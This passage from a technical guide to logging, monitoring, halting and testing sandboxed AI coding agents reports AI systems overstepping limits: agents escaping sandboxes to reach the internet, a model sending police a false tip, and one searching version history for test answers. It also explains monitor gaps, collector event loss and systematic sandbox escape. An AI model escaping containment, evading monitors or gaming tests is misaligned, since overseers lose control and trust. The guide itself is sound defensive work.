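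Reconciling logs works only if two systems record the same action independently, and it can't find an event that both missed. A file change inside the microVM may have no second record to compare.

### Event volume and losses under load

Logging tool calls takes little time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for their full system, against 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. At that rate, logging the build-repair agent's 8,000 daily calls with the full system would take less than half a second and about 4 MB, though long build logs would need more space. About one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds because the system also prepared a blockchain transaction. Most test events were synthetic. On 38 events from real coding-agent runs, the system added about 14 microseconds per event.

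Kernel events are far more numerous. A busy build might generate 5,000 a second:

```
5,000 events × 1,200 seconds × 200 runs = 1.2 billion events a day
1.2 billion events × 300 bytes          = 360 GB a day
```

If a collector can't keep up, its buffer fills and it usually discards events. A single busy program can cause this without administrator rights, as Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, showed with the commercial logger Sysdig. They and two other teams measured the losses:

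| Measured by | Logger | Events lost |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | QuickLog2, based on auditd | 31–98% |
| Zhao and colleagues | eAudit, based on eBPF | 0–4.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Nitro, based on eBPF | 0–2.2% |
| Houssel and colleagues | SPADE, based on auditd | 91–99% |
| Houssel and colleagues | eAudit, based on eBPF | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | Sysdig | Up to 90% |

One of the seven tests by Zhao and colleagues compiled the Linux kernel, a task that resembles the build-repair agent's work. QuickLog2 lost 31% of events in that test, while eAudit and Nitro lost none. Zhao's team developed Nitro, but two separate teams found that eAudit lost few or no events.

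Choosing an eBPF tool doesn't guarantee a complete log. Houssel and colleagues also tested two eBPF systems that build a graph of how processes and files affect one another, and both lost at least 90% of events in most tests. eAudit writes a plain stream of events, which avoids the work of building a graph. General-purpose collectors, which include Tetragon and Tracee, also lost a considerable share of events when they monitored many system calls.

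An audit system can lose events even when they arrive at a modest rate. In *Ellipsis* (2022), Linux's audit system lost events from a drone's flight-control program whenever the program ran its control loop more than 100 times a second. Enlarging the buffer to 50K didn't prevent the losses.

Zhao and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues deliberately overloaded the collectors, so their percentages don't predict losses in an ordinary build. But Houssel and colleagues chose tests to represent common production workloads, and the drone's program ran at rates it supports, so a collector can lose events without a deliberate overload. The company can measure its own losses by starting a known number of processes during a busy build and counting the records. If it starts 50,000 processes and finds 49,000 records, the collector lost 2%.

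### Sampling, filtering and blocking

Keeping a random sample of events works for estimating how often something happens, but poorly for investigating a single run. If the company keeps one event in a hundred, it has a 1% chance of keeping the one record that shows a program reading a key. Even if an attack generates ten events, the chance of keeping any of them is only about 10%. Sampling whole runs is more useful. Keeping everything from ten of the 200 daily runs cuts the volume by 95% and leaves ten complete histories, but no kernel events from the other 190.

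With filtering, the company would keep only certain kinds of event, such as new processes, network connections, writes outside the workspace and reads of sensitive files. If those make up 2% of events, the volume falls to 24 million events and 7.2 GB a day. However, an investigator may later need something the filter removed. For example, a filter that drops all file reads also drops the evidence that a program read a credential.

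Filtering as early as possible adds the least processor time. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and logged only one. In the test that started many processes, filtering before the sensor's program ran added 0.45% to processor time, compared with 0.85% for filtering inside that program and 1.66% for filtering after collection. Filtering before the program runs requires Linux 6.0 or later.

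Removing repeated events is a milder kind of filtering. A variant of Nitro drops an event if the same process made the same call with the same arguments within the past second. Zhao and colleagues found that this reduced logging overhead by a further 34% on average. Counting the dropped events would preserve a record that, for example, a program opened one file 500 times.

Blocking makes programs wait until the collector has stored their events. This loses no events, but one busy program can slow every other program on the machine. Jiang and colleagues found that central collectors that kept every event slowed three ordinary applications by up to 59.1% on average while another program generated a flood of events. In their own system, NoDrop, each program uses its own share of processor time to store its events. With NoDrop, the three applications slowed by 4.0% on average.

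A separate collector in each microVM gives the build-repair company similar protection, because a run that generates too many events can fill only its own buffer. Hostile code could still fill that buffer and cause records of its own run to be lost, which is another reason not to rely on the kernel sensor alone.

The company should use blocking for the records that matter most, so that the proxy or gateway refuses any request it can't record. Each run makes only one tool call every 30 seconds, so waiting for each record to be saved barely slows the work. For kernel events, filtering and counting any losses is more practical, because stopping the compiler whenever the log fell behind could make repairs fail.

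Ghosh's system combines these approaches. If the signer stops responding, the sandbox can't start new commands or connections. If the system can't save an important record, such as the use of a secret, it stops the sandbox and notes the gap. When the sandbox's rules block more than 20 connections a second, the system logs only a count of the rest. Ghosh did not measure how much the signing slows an agent down.

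The company also has to decide how long to keep each log. OpenAI's timeline of the July incident begins with a file that an agent wrote to the package store on 20 April, 90 days before the alert of 19 July. A company that deleted its logs after a week could not have traced events back that far. At 512 bytes each, tool-call records take up only about 1.5 GB a year, so the company can keep them for years. Unfiltered kernel events take up 2.5 TB a week, so the company could delete them after a few days unless it is investigating a run.

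### Removing secrets without losing evidence

A detailed log can become a new place to steal credentials from. Tool results may contain passwords that a program printed, and transcripts may contain customers' names or employees' messages.

The safest method is never to write the secret to the log. Ghosh's system records that the agent used a secret called `GH` with a particular host, but not the secret's value. In the Kubernetes audit log, the company should record who read or changed a secret but leave out the content of the request and response, because recording it would copy the secret into the log.

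Other sensitive values need a replacement that still allows comparison, such as a keyed hash, which gives the same code each time the same value appears. If a filter replaced every email address with the word "removed", an investigator couldn't tell whether three records concerned one person or three. An ordinary hash is unsafe because anyone with a staff list could hash every address and look for matches. The key should stay outside the log, with the few people allowed to make such comparisons.

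Filters that redact secrets from logs match only the formats they were written for, so some secrets will get through. A filter should replace just the sensitive value and leave the command, destination and time intact. It should run before the logger adds the record to the hash chain, because changing the record afterwards would look like tampering.

Sometimes an investigator needs the full content, such as the sentence that misled the agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep a hash of the content in the chained record and can store the content separately, encrypting each item with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can check those items against their hashes, but can't read the other 997.

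The separation also lets the company destroy content without breaking the chain when it has to delete personal data. In their design, however, deleting one item's key is not enough. The system derives that key from a batch key, which it derives from a master secret, so anyone who holds either can recreate it. Giving each item a random key would simplify deletion. The hash should also cover a random value stored with the content. Otherwise, someone could guess a short deleted item, such as a phone number, and confirm the guess against the hash left in the log.

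## Detecting misuse and stopping an agent

The build-repair company's logs will record most misuse, but the company also has to notice it in time to limit the damage. A run lasts only 20 minutes, and the sandbox disappears when the run ends.

### Four kinds of detection

| Method | What raises an alert | A common false alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | An act on a list of forbidden ones | A rule that matches harmless files | Harm done through permitted acts |
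| Learned baselines | A departure from past behaviour | An unusual but honest repair | Misuse that resembles normal work |
| Decoy credentials | Use of a key that no task needs | A security scanner that tests the key | An agent that uses only its own access |
| A second model | An action or alert that the model finds suspicious | Honest work that looks risky | Text that misleads both models |

Fixed rules are suited to detecting actions that the agent never needs for its work. Agents set off many ordinary rules, but the vendor Elastic advises against exempting an approved agent and every program it starts. Even for approved agents, it would keep alerts on for when a service starts a shell or downloader, a program collects credentials, someone uses those credentials, or an unfamiliar program contacts an unusual destination. The build-repair agent starts a shell in every run, so the first alert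 is useless for it. The other three events should almost never occur in a legitimate repair.

A decoy credential looks real but gives access to nothing, and the service that issued it reports any attempt to use it. The build-repair agent's container holds only placeholder credentials, so the company can put a decoy where cloud keys usually sit. The alert should trigger when something tries to use the decoy rather than when something reads the file, because an agent searching the file system for an error message may read it by accident. Decoys can work quickly, as the earlier experiment with keys in public container images showed.

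### Whether baselines fail for agents

Magallon (2026), in *Agentic AI Tooling*, argues that "traditional behavioral baselines do not work for AI agents". Besides the variation between runs described earlier, Magallon points out that agents normally run shell commands and read files in ways that would look alarming in a web server. Magallon gives no measurements and writes for Sysdig, which sells detection rules for agents, but the argument also counts against Sysdig's older products, which rely on baselines.

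The claim holds for the steps an agent takes, but a narrow task also fixes some things that don't depend on the steps:

| What the company measures | Value as a baseline for the build-repair agent |
|---|---|
| Destinations contacted | Good: every run uses the same four |
| Repositories read | Good: one per run |
| Number of tool calls | Fair: a high number may only mean a hard repair |
| Files changed | Poor: it depends on the fault |
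| Programs started | Poor: it depends on the fault and on the model |

Magallon's remedy is similar. If the sandbox permits only what the task needs, its limits become the baseline, and an attempt to cross them raises the alert.

The company can test any baseline on its own records. It could learn the normal range from 20 days, or 4,000 runs, and count how many of the next 2,000 runs fall outside it. If 100 do, the baseline will raise about ten alerts a day, nearly all of them false. If two do, it will raise one every five days. A learning period of one hour, which Palo Alto Networks' product uses to study an image, would be too short because the agent would complete only about eight runs. The company also has to relearn and retest the baseline whenever it changes the model.

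The scaling agent's task is even narrower. If the agent has always kept a service between 4 and 20 copies, a request for 200 is easy to spot, whatever led to it.

### What Falco and Tetragon can see and block

| | Falco | Tetragon |
|---|---|---|
| What it watches | Mainly system calls | Kernel functions named in a policy |
| Where it applies its rules | In an ordinary program outside the kernel | Mostly inside the kernel |
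| What it can do | Report the event | Report it, make the call fail or kill the process |
| A gap of its own | Work requested through io_uring, a Linux interface that avoids a separate system call for each operation | Any function that the policy leaves out |

Falco usually reports an act after it has happened. Magallon's sample rule, for example, triggers only after the call that opens a file returns, and by then the program has the file open. Another program can then isolate the pod.

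Tetragon can act before a system call finishes. It can kill the process, but a write that has already begun may still reach the disk. It can also make the call fail, which prevents the write, and one policy can do both. A mistaken policy can kill the compiler during a legitimate repair, so the company should set each new policy to only report for a few days before it blocks anything.

The details of a rule matter as much as the choice of tool. Magallon's rule covers containers whose image name includes "ai-agent", so it would not match the build-repair agent, whose image is called `build-repair`. The rule looks for files in the root user's key directories and for any file whose name ends in `.env` or contains "credentials". Even with the image name corrected, it would miss keys in another user's home directory, and it would raise an alert whenever a test suite opened a file called `credentials_test.py`.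 Magallon calls the rule a starting point, and a team that copies a rule should first check that it fires on a planted file.

Neither tool can see everything that matters:

- A program can read its own environment variables from memory without making a system call.
- A call to the tool gateway looks like any other encrypted connection, and its effects happen on another machine.
- Kernel events don't show why the agent acted.

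The company can block io_uring with seccomp if its builds don't need it. Closing the other gaps requires records from the proxy and the gateway, and a way to work out what the agent was trying to do.

### Review by a second model

OpenAI checks its agents in four stages, so that only a small part of their activity reaches the expensive checks:

1. Small classifiers watch the model's internal activity and flag anything that might be a problem, accepting many false alarms.
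2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool calls.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the flagged cases and can run code in isolation to examine the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. A company that rents its model can't inspect the model's internal activity, so it would have to start with the reviewing model.

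In a replay of the July incident, the current monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after agents first left the sandbox, according to OpenAI. That would have been early enough in July but too late for the build-repair agent, whose runs last 20 minutes. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI reviews its most advanced training runs at the end of each turn and is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

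Short runs therefore need some review before the agent acts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If such a check took two seconds per call, it would add 80 seconds to each 40-call run. The build-repair company could check only the calls that affect something outside the sandbox and review the rest afterwards.

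The reviewer also needs enough context to judge an action, and that context may contain the text that misled the agent. Showing the reviewer only the task and the proposed call makes it less likely to be misled too, but it may then fail to see why an odd-looking command is reasonable. One compromise is to review the call without the transcript first, then give the full transcript only to a second reviewer that can raise an alert but can't dismiss one.

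### Anthropic's October 2026 report

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when, on 18 July, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, but the department called the delay unacceptable.

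This case is hard for most detectors. Claude's instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms, so it broke no rule. A kernel sensor would have recorded an ordinary connection to a public website. To detect the misuse, a person or a model had to read what Claude typed into the form.

Anthropic had already found more serious cases by reading old transcripts. On 23 July, it began reviewing its cybersecurity evaluations, found signs that Claude may have reached the internet, and stopped all such evaluations the same day. The earliest incidents dated from April, at least 12 weeks before Anthropic discovered them.

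After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also tested new detection and blocking tools on the reported cases, and the tools blocked all of them, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the test doesn't measure how well the tools would handle a new kind of mistake.

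### Why most alerts are false

Suppose one in 10,000 of the build-repair agent's tool calls is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful calls but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

```
harmful calls:  8,000 ÷ 10,000  = 0.8 a day
true alerts:    0.8 × 90%       = 0.72 a day
false alerts:   7,999.2 × 1%    = 80 a day
```

Only about one alert in 112 flags a harmful call. Harmful calls are so rare that even a good detector, with a small error rate on harmless calls, produces far more false alerts than true ones. At five minutes each, reviewing the alerts takes nearly seven hours a day, and the reviewer soon comes to expect every alert to be false.

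Catching every harmful call, instead of 90% of them, would add about one true alert every 12 days. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove 72 false alerts a day, which would help the person reading the alerts much more. A second model can help by triaging the alerts. If it dismisses 95% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the true ones, about four false alerts a day remain, and one alert in seven is true. However, the two stages together catch 81% of harmful calls, compared with 90% for the first stage alone.

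OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity that its first stage didn't flag, to learn what that stage misses. This suits a company with enormous traffic, but at the build-repair agent's volume, a 5% sample would contain a missed harmful call only about once in 250 days.

### Joining alerts by run

Harmful calls often come in groups, because an agent that is refused may try another route. Several odd calls in one run are therefore more worrying than a single one, which may mean little. Elastic sells a tool that uses a language model to combine alerts from many machines and clusters into a single account of an attack. It demonstrated the tool by replaying the Hugging Face attack with mock data, but didn't report an error rate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar move to monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions, after a long-running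 model failed in ways that earlier evaluations hadn't captured. The build-repair company can group calls by the run number that the tool gateway assigns.

Suppose the harmful calls come five to a run, so that there is one harmful run about every six days. The company changes its rule to alert only when the detector flags at least three calls in the same run:

| | Alert on every flagged call | Alert on three flagged calls in a run |
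|---|---|---|
| False alerts a day | 80 | 1.5 |
| Harmful runs detected | Nearly all | 99% |
| Share of alerts that are true | Under 1% | About 10% |

These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. An agent repairing a login test handles passwords throughout the run, and a reviewing model might flag ten of its calls. If all 80 false flags fell in eight such runs, the new rule would raise eight false alerts a day instead of 1.5. Misses can cluster too. If the text that misled the agent also misleads the reviewing model, the model may miss all five harmful calls, and the 99% no longer applies.

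Combining signals that fail for different reasons helps. A connection refused by the firewall and a tool call flagged by a model are fairly independent signals, because the firewall's decision doesn't depend on the build log. Two language models that read the same transcript may make mostly the same mistakes, in which case the second adds little.

The three-call rule will usually miss a run with a single harmful call. The company should keep immediate alerts for events that are serious on their own and rarely cause false alarms, such as the use of a decoy credential.

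### OpenAI's 35-second halt system

In September, an OpenAI agent used name lookups to question an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and ended it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

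OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, explains how the company now combines monitoring with isolation at each stage of a model's development. Part of the arrangement is a halt system called Control Room, which stops further model output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to OpenAI. It works as follows:

1. Each research job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier.
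2. The job sends the identifier with every request for model output.
3. Before answering, the servers that run the model ask Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. When a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as stopped, and the servers refuse its later requests.

OpenAI put the check in the few programs that serve the models, so it doesn't depend on the job's own code, which researchers write and change often. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the servers refuse every request if Control Room itself fails. The 35-second delay occurs because the servers reuse stored permissions for a short time instead of checking each of a huge number of requests with Control Room. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

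In 35 seconds, one build-repair run makes about one tool call, and 700 agents working at the same pace make about 800. The 35 seconds also begin only when the stop order arrives. In September, even a perfect halt system would not have shortened the 18 minutes before a person began to look, and it could have saved the following two and a half hours only if somebody had decided to use it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published neither independent test results nor the number of times false alerts stopped a job.

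The build-repair company can build a small stop control at its model endpoint, because every model call passes through it. The endpoint checks a list of stopped runs before it forwards a call, and refuses all calls if it can't read the list. Losing access to the list would therefore delay repairs, but that delay is tolerable.

Refusing model calls doesn't stop programs that are already running. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) notes that under Control Room, a stopped job's code keeps running. A script the agent started earlier can therefore keep sending data with whatever network access and credentials it has.

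### The order of a stop

| Step | What is gained by acting fast | What evidence is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Halt new runs and refuse the suspect run's model calls | The agent makes no further decisions, and no new run reads the same malicious text | The agent's next moves, which might have revealed its aim |
| 2. Cut the sandbox's network | Programs left running can't send data or receive commands | The destinations they would have contacted next |
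| 3. Revoke credentials | Copies stop working elsewhere | What a thief would have done with them |
| 4. Preserve memory and logs | The copy captures programs and keys before they change | The last records, if the log collector freezes before sending them |
| 5. Rebuild | Repairs can resume | Everything that nobody has copied |

As a first step, responders can halt new runs before they know whether the alert is true. A new run starts about every seven minutes, so halting them for an hour delays only eight or nine repairs.

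Responders should cut the sandbox's network access before revoking credentials, because one network change affects every program in the sandbox, whereas revocation may involve several services. If a credential has already left the sandbox, the order matters less, and one person should cut the network while another revokes credentials. Before the cut, responders can save a list of open connections if this takes only seconds. They should also check that the cut blocks connections that are already open, because Kubernetes leaves this to the network software, some of which applies a new policy only to new connections. They should leave the route to the log store open.

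Responders should revoke a credential by disabling it instead of deleting it, and the service should keep logging refused attempts to use it. A request made with a disabled credential shows that somebody has a copy and where they are using it.

Responders should pause the build-repair agent's microVM and save its memory and disk before deleting the pod. Deleting a pod is the quickest way to stop it, but this also destroys the best evidence. The agent's working files are in temporary volumes that Kubernetes deletes with the pod, and the contents of memory are lost too. Memory may hold a program that the agent never saved to disk, or the key to a file it encrypted. Firecracker can save the memory and disk with the same kind of snapshot that speeds up start-up, and a team using Kata should check beforehand whether its set-up can do so. Saving 8 GB at 500 MB a second takes about 16 seconds. The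 snapshot may contain secrets, so few people should have access to it.

The company's normal clean-up can destroy this evidence. The software that starts each run deletes the sandbox when the run ends, so an alert raised at a random moment during a run leaves ten minutes on average before the sandbox is deleted. The alert should therefore suspend the clean-up for that run immediately, before anyone reads it. If the alert comes after the run has ended, investigators have only the logs and the proposed patch.

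Rebuilding means starting again from known images, with new credentials, instead of repairing the affected machine. Responders should rebuild only after they know how the agent got in and have closed that route. In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within about a day after its evaluations resumed. If a business can't wait, it can restart the agent with fewer permissions, for example by letting the agent diagnose failures but not propose changes.

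### Who may stop a run without asking

Wrongly stopping a build-repair run wastes at most 20 minutes of machine time and delays the repair. The company can therefore let the on-call responder, the engineers who maintain the agent and the owner of any system the run is affecting stop it without approval. The on-call responder should also be able to halt all runs and cut their network access. Service owners should agree in advance which credentials the responder may disable at night.

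Software can stop runs too. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend a priority alert that pages the person on call and automatically pauses the affected run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The practicality of this depends on the false-alarm rate. If the build-repair company stopped a run at every flagged call, it would stop about 66 of its 200 daily runs, nearly all of them legitimate. With the three-call rule, it would wrongly stop one or two a day if errors are independent. Outsiders who can write to build logs could also trigger stops on purpose, so the company should watch for a sudden rise in stops.

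Some agents need a safe state to stop in. If the scaling agent halts during a busy hour, the number of copies of the service stays fixed, and the service may fail as traffic grows. Its operators should choose a number of copies that can handle the busiest hour, have ordinary software apply it when the agent stops, and page a person to take over.

Restarting an agent should be harder than stopping it. Before a restart, one named person should confirm what caused the alert and what has changed, and record the decision. That person shouldn't be responsible for the delayed work, because an engineer waiting for a build has an incentive to believe that the alert was false.

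## Testing whether the controls hold

A rule can contain a typo, apply to the wrong namespace or never load, and nobody may notice until an agent takes an action the rule should have blocked. Before the build-repair agent starts work, the company should try the forbidden actions itself and check that the system refuses, records and reports each one.

### Six acceptance tests

In the table, a page wakes the on-call responder, while an ordinary alert joins any others from the same run.

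| Harmless probe | Expected refusal | Log entry | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the sandbox, connect to a test server that the company runs on the internet | The connection fails | Firewall: run, destination, refusal | Ordinary |
| With a token for the sandbox's service account, ask Kubernetes to create a pod, as a dry run | Kubernetes refuses | Kubernetes audit log: account, request, refusal | Page |
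| Revoke a working test token, then use it again | Source control refuses | Source control: token's name, refusal | Page |
| Use the decoy key from a machine outside the sandbox | The issuing service refuses | Issuing service: key's name, sender's address | Page |
| From the sandbox, create an empty file beside the compilers | The write fails | Kernel sensor: process, path, error | Ordinary |
| Stop the tool gateway's log collector, then request a build log | The gateway refuses | Log store: last record received, length of the gap | Page |

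In a dry run, Kubernetes checks permissions and admission policies but changes nothing. The sandbox has no token, so the defender has to create one for this test. The defender should also confirm separately that the sandbox can't reach the API server.

The decoy test starts outside the sandbox because the firewall would block a request from inside, and the issuing service would never receive the key. For the revoked token, the tester should repeat the request every ten seconds and record how long the token keeps working. In the last test, the log store has to raise the alert because a stopped collector can't send one.

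Each test of a blocked action needs a matching action that should succeed. If the sandbox's whole network is down, the forbidden connection fails and the test passes even if the control doesn't work, so the probe should also fetch a package from the mirror. The tester should also check the outside server's log, because data can arrive even when the sandbox reports a timeout. To test name lookups, the probe can look up an invented name under a domain the company owns, and the company can then check whether the query reached that domain's name server.

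These tests can catch simple mistakes, such as an open internet route that one test connection can reveal. In some of the 2026 incidents, configuration errors left such routes open while the models' instructions described a simulation, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at the security vendor Forescout.

The alert needs testing all the way to the person who receives it. *Six results from building agent containment*, a 2026 post by a developer with a business in this area, describes a safeguard that passed 24 unit tests but could never have triggered. The safeguard carried part of an agent's risk score from one session to the next, to catch attacks spread over many sessions. A wrongly set limit let at most 0.10 carry over, but crossing the threshold required 0.12. The tests checked the arithmetic, which was correct, but not whether the score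 could reach the threshold.

If an alert is also meant to stop the run, the test should continue until the run has stopped. In OpenAI's September incident, the alert worked but the automatic stop didn't.

A script, rather than the model, should run the sandbox probes, using the same image and specification as a real run. *sandbox-probe*, an open tool from the security consultancy ControlPlane, lists what a program inside a sandbox can reach. If the agent's own software creates the sandbox, the user has to ask the agent to run the tool. ControlPlane warns that the tool doesn't guard against an agent rewriting the results.

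### What a clean result shows

Suppose the forbidden connection fails in all 300 trials. If the control really let 1% of attempts through, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be:

```
0.99^300 = 0.049, or about 5%
```

Suppose a company tests a control 300 times and sees no failures. If the control's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be only about 5%, and a higher rate would make it even less likely. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. With no failures in n trials, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

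A 1% failure rate is still high for a security boundary, because an agent that used all 40 tool calls in a run to try the forbidden connection would get through in about one run in three.

The calculation also requires independent trials. A firewall that blocks an address once will usually block it 300 times, so repeating the probe in one sandbox adds little. Running it once in each of 300 new sandboxes is more informative because it can expose occasional faults, such as a sandbox that starts before its network rules apply.

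An agent can search for a way out of its sandbox systematically rather than at random. Suppose a sandbox has 50 possible ways out and the company has closed 49. A single random attempt would succeed 2% of the time, but an agent that tries each route in turn will find the open one by its fiftieth attempt. If the company tested only the 49 closed routes, every test would pass even though the agent could still escape.

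According to OpenAI's timeline of the July incident, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package store failed on 6 July, about 12 hours after it came online. About 35 hours later, an agent reached the internet through the same service by exploiting a different flaw. Three refusals are far too few to show that the control rarely fails, and even 3,000 refusals on the first route would not have tested the second.

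More capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, according to Anthropic. Its Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

The same limits apply to vendors' claims. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* reports that none of the company's attacking agents has escaped its sandboxes so far. No escapes in 30 independent attempts would still be compatible with an escape rate of nearly 10%. With 3,000 attempts, the highest compatible rate would be about 0.1%, but only for attempts like the ones those agents made. A buyer should therefore ask how many attempts the agents made, which models they used and what they tried.

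### Scoring the sandbox layer by layer

Acceptance tests check the controls that the company remembered to include. To find missing ones, it can use georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a public scoring system that appeared in March 2026. Version 1.0 is still open to community review. It divides sandboxing into seven layers and rates the strength of each on the 0 to 4 scale mentioned earlier for network rules:

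| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces a limit |
| 1 | The program in the sandbox can ignore or bypass the limit |
| 2 | Separate software enforces the limit, but an operator can change it |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can weaken it during the session |
| 4 | The protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox, or hardware separates the two |

It also rates how finely each control can distinguish between actions, from 0 to 3, and lists the systems each product runs on.

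The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, assigns strength scores to common mechanisms. Using it, the build-repair agent might score as follows, assuming the hurried set-up had no resource limits and kept only the agent's own transcript:

| Layer | Hurried set-up | Before | Hardened set-up | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | Container with the engine socket | 1 | MicroVM | 4 |
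| Resource limits | None | 0 | Fixed processor and memory allocation | 4 |
| File system | Container's files, but the socket opens the host's | 1 | Separate file system with a read-only image | 4 |
| Network | Host network, unrestricted | 0 | Kernel filter with four destinations | 3 |
| Credentials | Tokens in environment variables | 0 | Credential proxy | 4 |
| Actions | Merge rights in 60 repositories | 0 | Fixed rules check each proposed change | 2 |
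| Logs | Transcript inside the container | 1 | Outside logs with a hash chain | 3 |
| Total | | 3 | | 24 |

Some of these scores require judgement. An ordinary container earns 2 for isolation, but the engine socket limits the score to 1 because it gives code a way around that isolation. An agent that can only propose actions earns 3 for the actions layer, while the build-repair agent gets 2 because it still runs commands itself. The guide gives kernel network filters 3, but a strict scorer might choose 2 because an administrator can edit a Cilium policy during a run.

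The taxonomy lists the seven scores separately because sandboxes with the same total can protect against different things. If the company forgot the network policy, the hardened sandbox's total would fall only from 24 to 21, the same total as a sandbox that scored 3 on every layer. The taxonomy sets minimum scores for each of seven threats. The sandbox with 3 on every layer meets them all, while the one with the open network meets them for persistence, escape and resource exhaustion but only partly covers data theft, supply-chain compromise, destructive actions and movement to other systems.

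georgebuilds says the most common set-up combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, and calls this a false sense of security.

A sandbox can score well on every layer and still have a way out. The build-repair agent's network would score 3 even if the package mirror could reach the internet, because the score describes the sandbox's own filter. Writing in TechRadar, Coder's chief executive estimated from public disclosures that OpenAI's network score was 2 during the July incident. The taxonomy counts a 2 as protection against data theft, yet the agents got out through a permitted service. The chief executive also points out that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails and doesn't measure how quickly an alert reaches a person. The revoked-token and alert tests cover part of that gap.

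Because no product is strong on every layer, georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the higher score on each layer. This works only if the products function together. A kernel sensor on the host might score 3 for logs and a microVM might score 4 for isolation, but the sensor would miss most of what happens inside the microVM.

The project's test program, `ast-probe`, can check a combination from inside the sandbox. It avoids destructive actions, for example by opening a protected file for writing and closing it without writing anything. However, it mistakes some virtual machines for unprotected processes, and it can't detect logging outside the sandbox. It would score the build-repair agent's logs too low, because the most reliable ones are outside. A team should use the `ast-probe` report alongside the acceptance tests. According to TechRadar, most of the taxonomy's published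 product scores come from documentation instead of hands-on tests.

### What the Kubernetes framework has yet to measure

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 framework, the source of several policies adapted in earlier sections, includes a matrix of ten threats against seven technical layers and a governance layer. For each threat, it marks every layer as a primary control, a supporting control or neither. At least two layers address each threat, and at least one primary control for each threat is outside the agent's process.

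The matrix records the author's assessment. The paper reports no measured attack success rates, delays or costs, and no attempt to break the design. It proposes these experiments:

| Experiment | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Plant injections in logs, events, annotations, configuration, tickets and tool descriptions | Useful work completed and attacks that succeed, with no controls, prompt defences only, each layer alone, and all layers |
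| Switch off the layers above each control | Whether the remaining control prevents the harm by itself |
| Time the controls | Delay per tool call, sandbox start-up time, and slowdown under gVisor and Kata |
| Record the work for people | Number of approvals per incident and how long each takes |

A company can already run the second experiment in a test cluster. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker plants an instruction in a log for an agent to scale the checkout service to zero. The tool gateway should reject the request, and if the gateway is misconfigured, the admission policy should reject it instead. A tester can check the admission policy by switching off the gateway's rule and sending the request as a dry run. The matrix lists admission as a primary control against this attack, but the published policy may allow the request because of the gap described earlier for requests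 that omit the number of copies.

The first experiment is harder because it needs realistic tasks as well as attacks. If it measured only attacks, blocking nearly everything the agent does would look like success. The company could test the build-repair agent on past build failures with known fixes, plant harmless instructions in half the logs, and count how many repairs the agent completes and how many planted instructions it follows.

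### When to test again

A passing result applies only to the version that the company tested.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model | Detection rules, false-alarm rates and open-ended attempts to get out |
| Tool or tool server | Its credentials, its permissions and the systems it can contact |
| Image | File restrictions, log collection and the isolation runtime actually in use |
| Permission | Everything the identity can now do, including indirectly |
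| Third-party kit | Where the proxy sends each credential, on the first run and on later ones |

A firewall rule doesn't depend on the model, so a test that tries to reach a forbidden destination should give the same result after a model change. But a new model may try a route that the old one didn't, and its normal behaviour may trigger different alerts. After a permission change, the tester should check what the agent's permissions allow in combination, since an agent that gains the right to create pods may also gain access to secrets.

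The Docker Sandboxes flaw appeared only after the first run, so a test that always began with a new installation would have missed it. A better test is to install a harmless kit, approve it, change its destination to another company server and run it again with a fake key.

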